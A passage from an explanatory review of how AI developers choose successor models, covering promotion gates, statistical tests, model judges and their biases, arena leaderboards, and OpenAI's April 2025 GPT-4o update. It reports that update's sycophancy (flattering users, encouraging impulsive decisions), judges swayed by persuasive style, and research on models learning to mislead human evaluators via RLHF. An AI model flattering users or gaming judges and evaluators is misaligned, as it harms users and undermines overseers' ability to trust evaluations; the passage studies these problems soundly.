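| 10 | +40 points | +3 points |
| 20 | +15 points | 0 points |
| 100 | +19 points | +16 points |

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the most precise gate, which was used to improve a customer-service agent built on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 4. The agent's own base model wrote new rules for it, and training adjusted its parameters. Each update had to beat the current version on 200 tasks with eight conversations per task, separately for retail and airline customers. The score difference had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 7.9 in the 16-question example.

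Any positive difference was enough for promotion. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a new set of rules would pass 81% of the time if it truly gained 1 point, 50% if it had no effect, and 10% if it truly lost 1.5 points. The agent got a second attempt after a rejection, which raised these figures to 96%, 75% and 19% if both attempts were of equal quality.

After two rounds, the success rate on benchmark tasks not used for selection rose from 72.6% to 85.1% in retail and from 56.0% to 75.5% in airline. For each of the eight promoted updates, the gain on the selection tasks was within 2.1 points of the gain on the benchmark. These results show that the gate's scores were trustworthy, but measuring how much the gate contributed would require an ungated run for comparison.

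Zhang and colleagues also reran the incumbent for each comparison instead of relying on old results. When the unchanged agent retried tasks it had always solved, it succeeded only 92.9% of the time, and it did better than before on tasks selected because it had failed them. Judging new rules against the old results would have reversed 22 of 60 decisions on whether to keep a batch of edits.

### Testing by betting

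*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) replaces greedy acceptance with a sequential test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question it bets half the current stake on the challenger, so the stake grows by half if the challenger was right and shrinks by half if the incumbent was. The test promotes the challenger when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, and more if there are any losses. If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

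Shawn compared greedy acceptance with PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 test questions and a separate audit on 120. In one experiment he planted a harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a large real improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three promotions per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the audit. PACE promoted the real improvement every time and nothing else. When Shawn made the planted instruction less harmful, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

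In the other experiment, no large gain was available, and the models chose their answers partly at random. Greedy acceptance promoted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest lost no accuracy, although none of its promoted changes had helped. PACE and a simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions each promoted less than one change per run.

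PACE's 5% limit on false promotions applies to each challenger separately, so twenty useless challengers could still produce one false promotion on average. The guarantee also holds only for a challenger chosen in advance and tested on fresh questions. Choosing the best of several challengers or reusing the questions voids it.

### Why the results differ

Wei and colleagues' gate is the rule that Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. It outperformed promoting everything, and stricter rules did not improve on it. These findings are compatible because even a noisy comparison rejects most changes that do serious damage, and the remaining errors are often small. With the 7-billion-parameter model on TREC and 256 questions, 16 of the 54 promotions under greedy acceptance were harmful, but only three lowered the score by more than 1.8 points.

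Whether a stricter test helps depends on how many real improvements there are to find. Shawn's experiments had either one large improvement, which any sensible test would detect, or none, so there was little for a strict test to miss. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC made roughly half of their gains after the first generation, through a series of further promotions. With 16 questions, a test that needs eight or more wins cannot detect most of these steps.

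The studies also measure success differently. Shawn counts useless promotions, and PACE prevents nearly all of them. Hu and Tang compare final accuracy, which a useless but harmless change doesn't affect. Someone who must review every change to a deployed system might reasonably care about the first measure, but only the second bears on whether selection produces better models. On that measure, adding test questions has a better record than making the rules stricter, although GEPA's results show that adding candidates can sometimes work just as well.

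### Conditions for a reliable gate

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives sufficient conditions for keeping the risk of a wrong promotion low over a whole run. Before each test, the developer fixes the challenger, the incumbent and the number of questions m. The questions must be new, and both versions answer the same ones. The gate promotes the challenger only if its average lead exceeds

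τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

Here τ is the true gain the challenger must exceed, δ is the tolerated risk of a wrong promotion in this test, and b is an allowance for differences between the test and real use. The chance of any wrong promotion in the run is then at most the sum of the δ values over all tests, including those the challenger failed.

Meeting these conditions takes large leads or many questions. With 16 questions, a 5% risk and both τ and b at zero, a challenger must win at least 13 questions even if there are no ties. One run by Hu and Tang tests up to 80 challengers. Keeping the total risk at 5% would require a lead of 24 points on each set of 256 new questions, which is more than the 7-billion-parameter model gained on TREC in an entire run. Lu's bound is conservative, and a method that accounts for ties would need fewer questions. Still, most loops that improve by small steps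 cannot achieve near-certainty about every step.

Keeping test questions secret does not remove the need for new ones. Lu imagines a hidden test of one task out of N, and N candidates that each solve a different task. Each candidate passes with probability 1/N. A developer who tries them all on the same hidden task will certainly promote one of them, without learning anything about its general ability.

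More questions reduce the noise term but leave b unchanged. In another of Lu's examples, a faulty measure always gives a worse challenger the highest possible lead, so a larger sample only increases confidence in the wrong decision. The value of b has to come from evidence other than the test scores. If a judge's opinion replaces the known correct answers, b also has to cover the judge's errors.

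## Language models as referees between models

A judge model used in place of known correct answers is usually reference-free, meaning that it compares two answers without a correct answer to check them against. A small sample of its verdicts is noisy, and some of its errors do not average out however many verdicts the developer collects.

### How a judge tournament runs

1. For each prompt, the judge receives the two versions' answers, labelled A and B. It replies that A is better, that B is better or that they tie, often after writing out its reasons.
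2. The judge then sees the same two answers in the opposite order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, use a cautious rule: an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a split verdict counts as a tie.
3. The challenger's win rate is its number of wins plus half its ties, divided by the number of prompts.
4. If there are more than two versions, a program fits a rating to each. It picks the ratings under which the observed verdicts are most probable, using the Elo formula for the chance that one version beats another.

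The method is popular because it is cheap. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared six answers to each of 650 questions, judging every pair in both orders, which requires 19,500 verdicts. They estimate that an inexpensive model can produce these verdicts in under an hour for less than $7, while human experts would need about 100 days and $82,000.

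### What an imperfect judge reports

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. The challenger is right with probability a and the incumbent with probability b. Let x be the probability that only the challenger is right, and y the probability that only the incumbent is. Prompts that both models get right add equally to a and b, so a − b = x − y.

When exactly one answer is right, the judge picks it with probability q. In the remaining pairs, where both answers are right or both are wrong, assume for now that each version wins half the time. The challenger's expected win rate is then

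W = qx + (1 − q)y + ½(1 − x − y) = ½ + (q − ½)(a − b).

This holds whether or not the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If the challenger is right 70% of the time, the incumbent 60% and the judge 60%, the measured win rate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 51%. A gate that requires more than 55% would normally reject this challenger, even though it answers ten more questions per hundred correctly than the incumbent.

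The table shows the same 10-point gain under better judges. The last column gives the number of prompts at which the challenger's expected lead over 50% equals two standard deviations. The last two columns treat every verdict as a win or a loss; ties would reduce the noise somewhat.

| Judge's accuracy q | Measured win rate | Chance of winning more than 220 of 400 | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
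| 60% | 51% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 70% | 52% | 11% | 2,500 |
| 80% | 53% | 20% | 1,100 |
| 90% | 54% | 33% | 625 |
| 100% | 55% | 48% | 400 |

Even with a perfect judge, the better version wins only 55% of comparisons, because pairs in which both answers are equally correct split evenly. A developer who relies on a judge therefore needs a lower threshold than AlphaGo Zero's and many more comparisons. With both, a judge only slightly more accurate than chance can still identify the better version.

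More comparisons do not help if the judge likes one version's style. Let s be the challenger's share of wins in the remaining pairs, instead of one half. The win rate becomes

W = ½ + (q − ½)(a − b) + (s − ½)(1 − x − y).

Suppose a challenger is worse than the incumbent, with a = 0.55 and b = 0.6, and a judge with q = 0.6 prefers the challenger's style in 55% of the remaining pairs. If the two versions make their mistakes independently, x is 0.22, y is 0.27 and the remaining pairs make up 51% of all pairs. The win rate is 0.5 − 0.005 + 0.0255, or about 52%. This is higher than the better challenger's win rate with an equally accurate judge that had no style preference. With enough prompts, a threshold between 51% and 52% would reliably promote the worse challenger.

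Successive versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so style influences the result even more. In Hu and Tang's loops, exactly one of the two versions was right on only about 3% to 20% of questions. If that share is 10% in the example, the two answers are both right or both wrong in the other 90% of pairs, and the worse challenger scores 54%.

### How often judges are right

In an early study from 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. This agreement rate can differ from q, since people can also prefer a wrong answer. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 3 of 20 when the prompt included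 a reference solution. In at least one case, the answers GPT-4 was judging misled it on a problem it could solve when asked separately.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test q directly. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs sets a right answer against a wrong one from the same model, so a judge gets little help from differences in style. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and picking a different answer in each order counts as an error.

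GPT-4o scored 51% when the prompt only asked for the better answer, and 57% when it first had to write its own answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with o1-preview scoring 75% and o3-mini, released in early 2025, scoring 81% at its highest reasoning setting. These scores probably understate q, because a split verdict counts as half a win in the formula but earns nothing on JudgeBench. GPT-4o's q could be from roughly 57% to 78%, depending on how many of its errors were split verdicts.

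A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on the second set, so it was somewhat harder in general, but most of the drop was specific to Claude. A developer who uses the incumbent as the judge should expect q to be low on the questions that are difficult for the incumbent.

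Judges have since improved. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), recent models were about 94% to 98% accurate on one subset of the benchmark. The prompt's wording changed the kind of mistake they made. For GPT-5.6 Terra, lenient verdicts made up 71% of errors with the basic prompt and 28% with the longest one, so verdicts from different prompts are not directly comparable.

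Model judges agree less closely with experts in law. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, to measure how well model judges match legal experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.72. The developers still chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were split more evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures. Gemini wrongly failed items about three times as often as it wrongly passed them.

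A judge therefore has no single value of q. It can be nearly perfect on most prompts and much less accurate on the few that separate a challenger from a similar incumbent.

### Position, length and self-preference

Many language-model judges favour an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 was inconsistent mostly because it chose whichever answer came first.

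Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 newer models. For each question in their easy set, six models of very different strength each wrote one answer. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. The table shows how often the verdict did not reverse when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
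| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students, with a different student judging each order, so they measure disagreement between people as well as any effect of position. The hard pairs are more relevant to a gate, because an incumbent and its challenger usually write similar answers. Judging both orders keeps position from favouring either version, but counting each split verdict as a tie pulls the win rate towards 50% and hides part of any real difference.

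Length bias is harder to cancel than position bias, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which one is longer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Answers with no relevant content have also achieved high win rates with automatic judges.

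Stronger models resist padding better, but a persuasive explanation can still sway them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can read both images and text, and 12 were more likely to accept an answer when a plausible explanation accompanied it. Adding more judges does not necessarily help, because panels and swaps in presentation order reduce the differences among judges but leave the biases they share (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 2026).

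The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but they had too little data to call this self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, though the size of the gap varied widely. *Legal Research Bench* found no such leniency. Each judge agreed least with the experts on answers from its own provider's models.

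Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer, but it might be just as likely to pick another model's answer with the same mistake. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. In the raw averages from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 appeared to overrate themselves and Grok 4.3 appeared to underrate itself, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

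This bias may affect a gate less than a public ranking. The incumbent and the challenger usually come from the same family, so a judge's bias toward that family should help both about equally. The challenger would still have an advantage if it alone had learned to write like the judge.

### Cycles in verdicts

A judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle comes entirely from the judge, unlike the cycles among Go programs, which arise from how the programs play against each other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B as a judge and found contradictions in its judgments of 15% of small groups of answers. Most involved ties, for example when the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C.

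Their remedy adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss separately over both orders, then takes the most probable result. This preserves slight preferences that a plain verdict would record as a tie, and it cut the share of contradictory groups to 4%. The verdicts become more coherent but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also be perfectly coherent.

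Feng and colleagues measure a judge's inconsistency by the fewest verdicts that would have to change for its verdicts on six answers to form a consistent ranking. The judge sees each of the 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard questions, an average of 4.1 verdicts would have to change. The judge contradicted itself between the two orders on a quarter of the pairs, an average of 3.75, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Position effects therefore account for nearly all of the inconsistency, although a contradictory pair can also hide a cycle, because the count can change whichever of its two verdicts removes the cycle.

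*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles on individual prompts can add up to cycles between whole models, so a ranking based on comparisons with one fixed model depends on which model that is. A gate has the same weakness, because it compares each challenger only with the incumbent. Rankings agreed better with human ones when every model was matched against every other and ratings were fitted to all the results. For successor selection, this means keeping old versions and including them in the match, as some Go developers did.

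### Finding the better model without finding the better answer

Mathematics problems have known solutions, so researchers can check whether the model a judge prefers is the stronger one. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used eight open models as both contestants and judges on three sets of problems. For each pair of answers, the judge decided whether both were right, only the first, only the second or neither.

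When exactly one answer was right, the best judges identified it in 66% to 80% of cases, depending on the problems. The smallest judge did so in 23% to 28%, about the rate expected from guessing among four verdicts. Yet in every pairing, all the large judges chose the better model's answers more often than the other model's, and the small judges did so in over 90% of pairings.

In this experiment, judges were useful for selecting versions but hardly for selecting individual answers, the reverse of what AlphaZero needed. When a judge picked one of two models' answers to each problem, its picks were on average at most 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the better model alone. A majority vote among the two answers and the judge's own solution was on average at least as accurate as the judge's picks.

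This is partly what the formula predicts, since small advantages add up over many prompts. But the judges also tended to favour stronger models. The best judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model was right, while judges' accuracy often fell below 20% when only the weaker model was right. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models explain their answers more convincingly. Simple statistics of word choice and grammar predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts.

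Such a bias helps as long as convincing writing and correct answers go together. A judge that must choose one answer might pick the right one 95% of the time when only the challenger is right, but 20% of the time when only the incumbent is. With a = 0.7, b = 0.6 and independent mistakes, the challenger wins 68% of comparisons and easily passes the gate. A challenger with the same convincing style that is right only 55% of the time (a = 0.55) also wins 68%. Training against a judge tends to produce such challengers, as a later section describes.

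The models compared in these experiments also ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Successive checkpoints of one model are much closer in ability, so a perfect record on these pairings does not show that judges can rank checkpoints.

### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist chooses among research ideas by running a tournament judged by a language model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a system of several agents that all run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0. After a scientist states a research goal, one agent writes hypotheses and another reviews them with the help of web searches. A ranking agent gives each new hypothesis an Elo rating of 1,200 and then compares hypotheses in pairs. When it compares top-ranked hypotheses, it simulates a debate of several turns before deciding which is better.

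Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The new hypotheses join the tournament without replacing existing ones, so a bad revision cannot displace a good idea. A separate agent summarises the recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. The pool of hypotheses improves while the model's parameters stay fixed.

Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, and the ratings had not levelled off by the end. Since the ratings come from the system's own judge, the rise could reflect better science or a better fit to the judge's preferences. Gottweis and colleagues therefore made several outside checks.

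The most direct test used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher Elo ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of questions. The tournament's ratings therefore carry information about correctness. The evidence that revision improves correctness is weaker. On the 134 questions where a revised answer came first, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.4% with revision, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −2 to 11 points.

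Research hypotheses are harder to judge than GPQA questions, which have definite answers. Gottweis and colleagues also tested the reviewing agent on ideas related to recent biology papers. A correct idea received a higher review score than an incorrect one 52% of the time, close to chance, and 60% of the time when the reviewer had the summary of recurring criticisms. On GPQA, the figure was about 63% to 65%. These figures are for the reviews, not the tournament debates, but they are close to the q of 60% in the worked example.

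In a blinded comparison on 11 research goals, biomedical experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Four models ranked without ties average 2.5 overall, so the experts' preference was slight.

Laboratory tests provide outcomes that do not depend on anyone's taste. Oncologists chose five of 30 top-ranked proposals for reusing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and tested them. Three of the five inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. In a second round, restricted to drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against a non-leukaemia control, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control.

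Experts chose which of the high-ranked proposals to test, and the laboratory tested no low-ranked ones for comparison. The results therefore show that the system can produce ideas worth testing, but not how much the tournament contributed. A separate case is more favourable to the ranking, because when Co-Scientist was asked how certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species, it ranked first the explanation that a research group had found in experiments but not yet published.

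### Evolution without an Oracle

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to make the judge's task easier. One agent splits an instruction into requirements that the judge can check separately, such as whether a chart has a title. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, writes four candidate solutions. A stronger one, GPT-4o, marks each requirement as met or not and explains what is missing. The candidates that meet the largest share of requirements become the parents of the next round, and the best one survives unchanged. After at most three rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring candidate.

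On DevAI, a benchmark of software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% for the best initial candidate to 61.9% after selection and revision. But the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. This is consistent with a drop from two projects to one out of 55, which is too small to show that the method made complete solutions rarer. There is also no sign that it made them more common, and a user who needs a working program may care more about complete solutions than about the average share of requirements met.

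Selection was based on the share of requirements met, so a candidate could advance by fixing several easy faults and leaving the difficult one. Splitting a task into parts makes each judgment more reliable, but it also replaces the original goal with the number of parts completed.

On two of the other three benchmarks, the judge agent that guided selection also gave the final scores. On BigGen, which tests abilities such as reasoning and planning, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. On MatPlotBench, where the judge compares a chart with a reference image, it rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. The system returns the candidate its judge rated highest, so the winner's curse alone would inflate these scores, and any bias in the judge would inflate them further.

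Zhao and colleagues tested how stable the judge was. When they added noise to the charts or made the judge's output more random, the correlation between single repeated ratings was still about 0.9. That rules out large random errors, but not a consistent bias, which would also produce scores that agree.

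## Human votes and arena ratings

Developers can also ask people which of two answers is better. The largest collection of such judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Its votes already play a part in successor selection. According to LMArena, they have changed how developers train models and which models they release. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June 2026 the site's paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year.

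### From votes to ratings

A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit ratings to all the votes at once, as in a judge tournament. Two models can get comparable ratings even if they were never paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules of April 2026, which require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. Near a 50% win rate, a rating's standard deviation is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. The arena can therefore usually detect the 35-point lead that AlphaGo Zero's gate required, but it often can't separate neighbouring models. Visitors keep bringing new prompts, so a model that gets lucky early loses its advantage as votes come in.

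A vote records which answer one person preferred on one prompt. That person is a good judge of whether a poem is funny or a summary is readable. They are less reliable on facts, because people often ask about things they do not know and do not have to check an answer before voting. When a voter cannot tell which answer is right, style can decide the vote, as it can for a judge model.

### Correcting for style

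In August 2024, the research group behind the arena tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the formula that predicts each vote. In a simplified form that considers only length, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A − γx)),

where r_A and r_B are the ratings, x is the difference in length between the two answers, and γ is a weight that the program fits along with the ratings. Suppose voters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A model that always writes the longer answer gains 35 points without this correction and none with it. The actual fit also corrects for formatting. When LMSYS applied it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

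LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added corrections for emojis and emotional tone. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more from May 2026, for comparisons that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, the same kind of position bias that judge models have. The other corrects for the advantage of models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat.

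All these weights come from correlations in the votes, so if longer answers also tend to contain more useful information, the correction removes some real quality along with the padding. Arena concedes a similar problem for tone, because cheerful answers may also be better. The fit can correct only for features it includes, so a false claim in a confident voice can still win votes. Style also affects different tasks differently. For models that search the web, Arena went back to uncorrected ratings as the default in August 2025 while it studied them.

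### Private testing and the best score

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million arena battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the arena. The team found that some developers tested many unreleased models anonymously, saw the ratings in private and published only the version they liked best. Meta privately tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

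This invites the winner's curse. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points. (A summary line in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 versions.)

In a test on the real arena, two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

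LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. In its simulation, the best of 50 identical submissions gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappeared as fresh votes arrived. This figure is plausible, because with a standard deviation of about 6 points, the best of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. LMArena also points out that the gap between the two identical copies is within the expected noise. That gap is about one standard error, and the gap between the two different versions is only about two.

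A more important objection, from LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the gain of about 100 points in the original simulation combined luck with real differences between versions. LMArena sees no problem with the real differences, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The revised figure of 50 points also combines the two. Picking the best of 20 versions would gain that much only if their measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the noise from 3,000 votes. Most of the gain would therefore come from versions that voters really did prefer.

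The formula for the winner's curse can separate luck from real preference in the winner's lead. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions with 3,000 votes each, and their true arena ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best one will measure about 24 points above the mean version. About 7 of those points are luck, which fresh votes will remove. The other 17 are real, but only in the sense that voters prefer this version. If it wins votes by flattery or fluent guessing, new voters will probably prefer it too, and the 17 points will remain. A competitor that submits a single version doesn't get this 17-point gain from selection, however many votes it collects.

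LMArena has the better case on how large the effect of luck is, but Singh and colleagues are right that private testing can change the ranking order. The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy and saw no academic lab using it. LMArena replies that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. But it also promised that a later version of the rules would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier rules had evidently left that unclear.

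Arena still lets developers withdraw an unreleased version before the public sees its rating, a practice Singh and colleagues wanted it to forbid. If a model was in anonymous testing before its release, Arena now labels its rating "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes can correct a rating that was high by luck, but developers who test more versions still have the advantage of more to choose from.

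### Access to the votes

Testing more versions also gives a developer more data, because a company that runs its own models for the arena sees every prompt sent to them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the 8.9% figure leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The two counts are close, since 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%. LMArena agrees that it shows the leading models more often, and says this gives visitors a better experience.

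Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they collected in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a test set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena.

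| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena correctly objects that no person voted in this experiment and that a fixed test with a model judge is not the arena. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's, but a correlation among existing models may weaken once developers train on arena data. The flat MMLU scores don't rule out broader improvement, because a multiple-choice test reveals little about how well a model writes. Still, the experiment shows that a model's win rate can double while its score on a knowledge test stays about the same.

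In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million of its votes, together with explicit scoring criteria, and that the model had reached second place in a live ranking. Winning votes may be the right goal for pictures, where people mostly want something they like, but it would be a riskier goal for answers about medicine or law.

### Llama 4's ranked version

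Selecting a version by votes helps users only if they get the version that won. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the arena had ranked a model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that this model was customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles for public review and added the version that people could download. Neither the statement nor Singh and colleagues establish whether the customised model was one of the 27 that Meta had tested privately.

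Arena has tightened its rules since then. A developer that wants an early rating for an upcoming model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the rating until it can test the model again. A developer can still optimise a model for votes under these rules, as long as it releases that model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

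OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is an unusually well-documented case of selecting a successor with human feedback. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's review.

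The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change on its own could not have revealed this combined effect.

The new version then went through three relevant checks:

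- In offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, it generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The results suggested that they liked it.
- Expert testers had long conversations with it. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of them specifically reported sycophancy.

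OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions should block an update that had scored well on every metric. It released the update because of positive signals from users and later called that the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

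A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's account gives no figures, but the users in the trial seem to have liked the new version. The trial was also not independent of the training, because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the new reward and one of the measures OpenAI used to compare versions in A/B tests. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them.

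Users' feedback after the release was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update, so users were not simply wrong. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short-term feedback can mislead because a user may enjoy a flattering answer and later be worse off for following it.

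OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Under these rules, a new version needs more than users' approval to replace the current one. The additional checks depend on someone anticipating the problem or noticing it in conversation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tests will not catch everything.

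### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

OpenAI's users rated answers during ordinary use. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people try hard to judge correctness and earn more for being right. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model.

Wen and colleagues had people evaluate a language model's work on two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct results, so they could check the evaluators' decisions. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students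 with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

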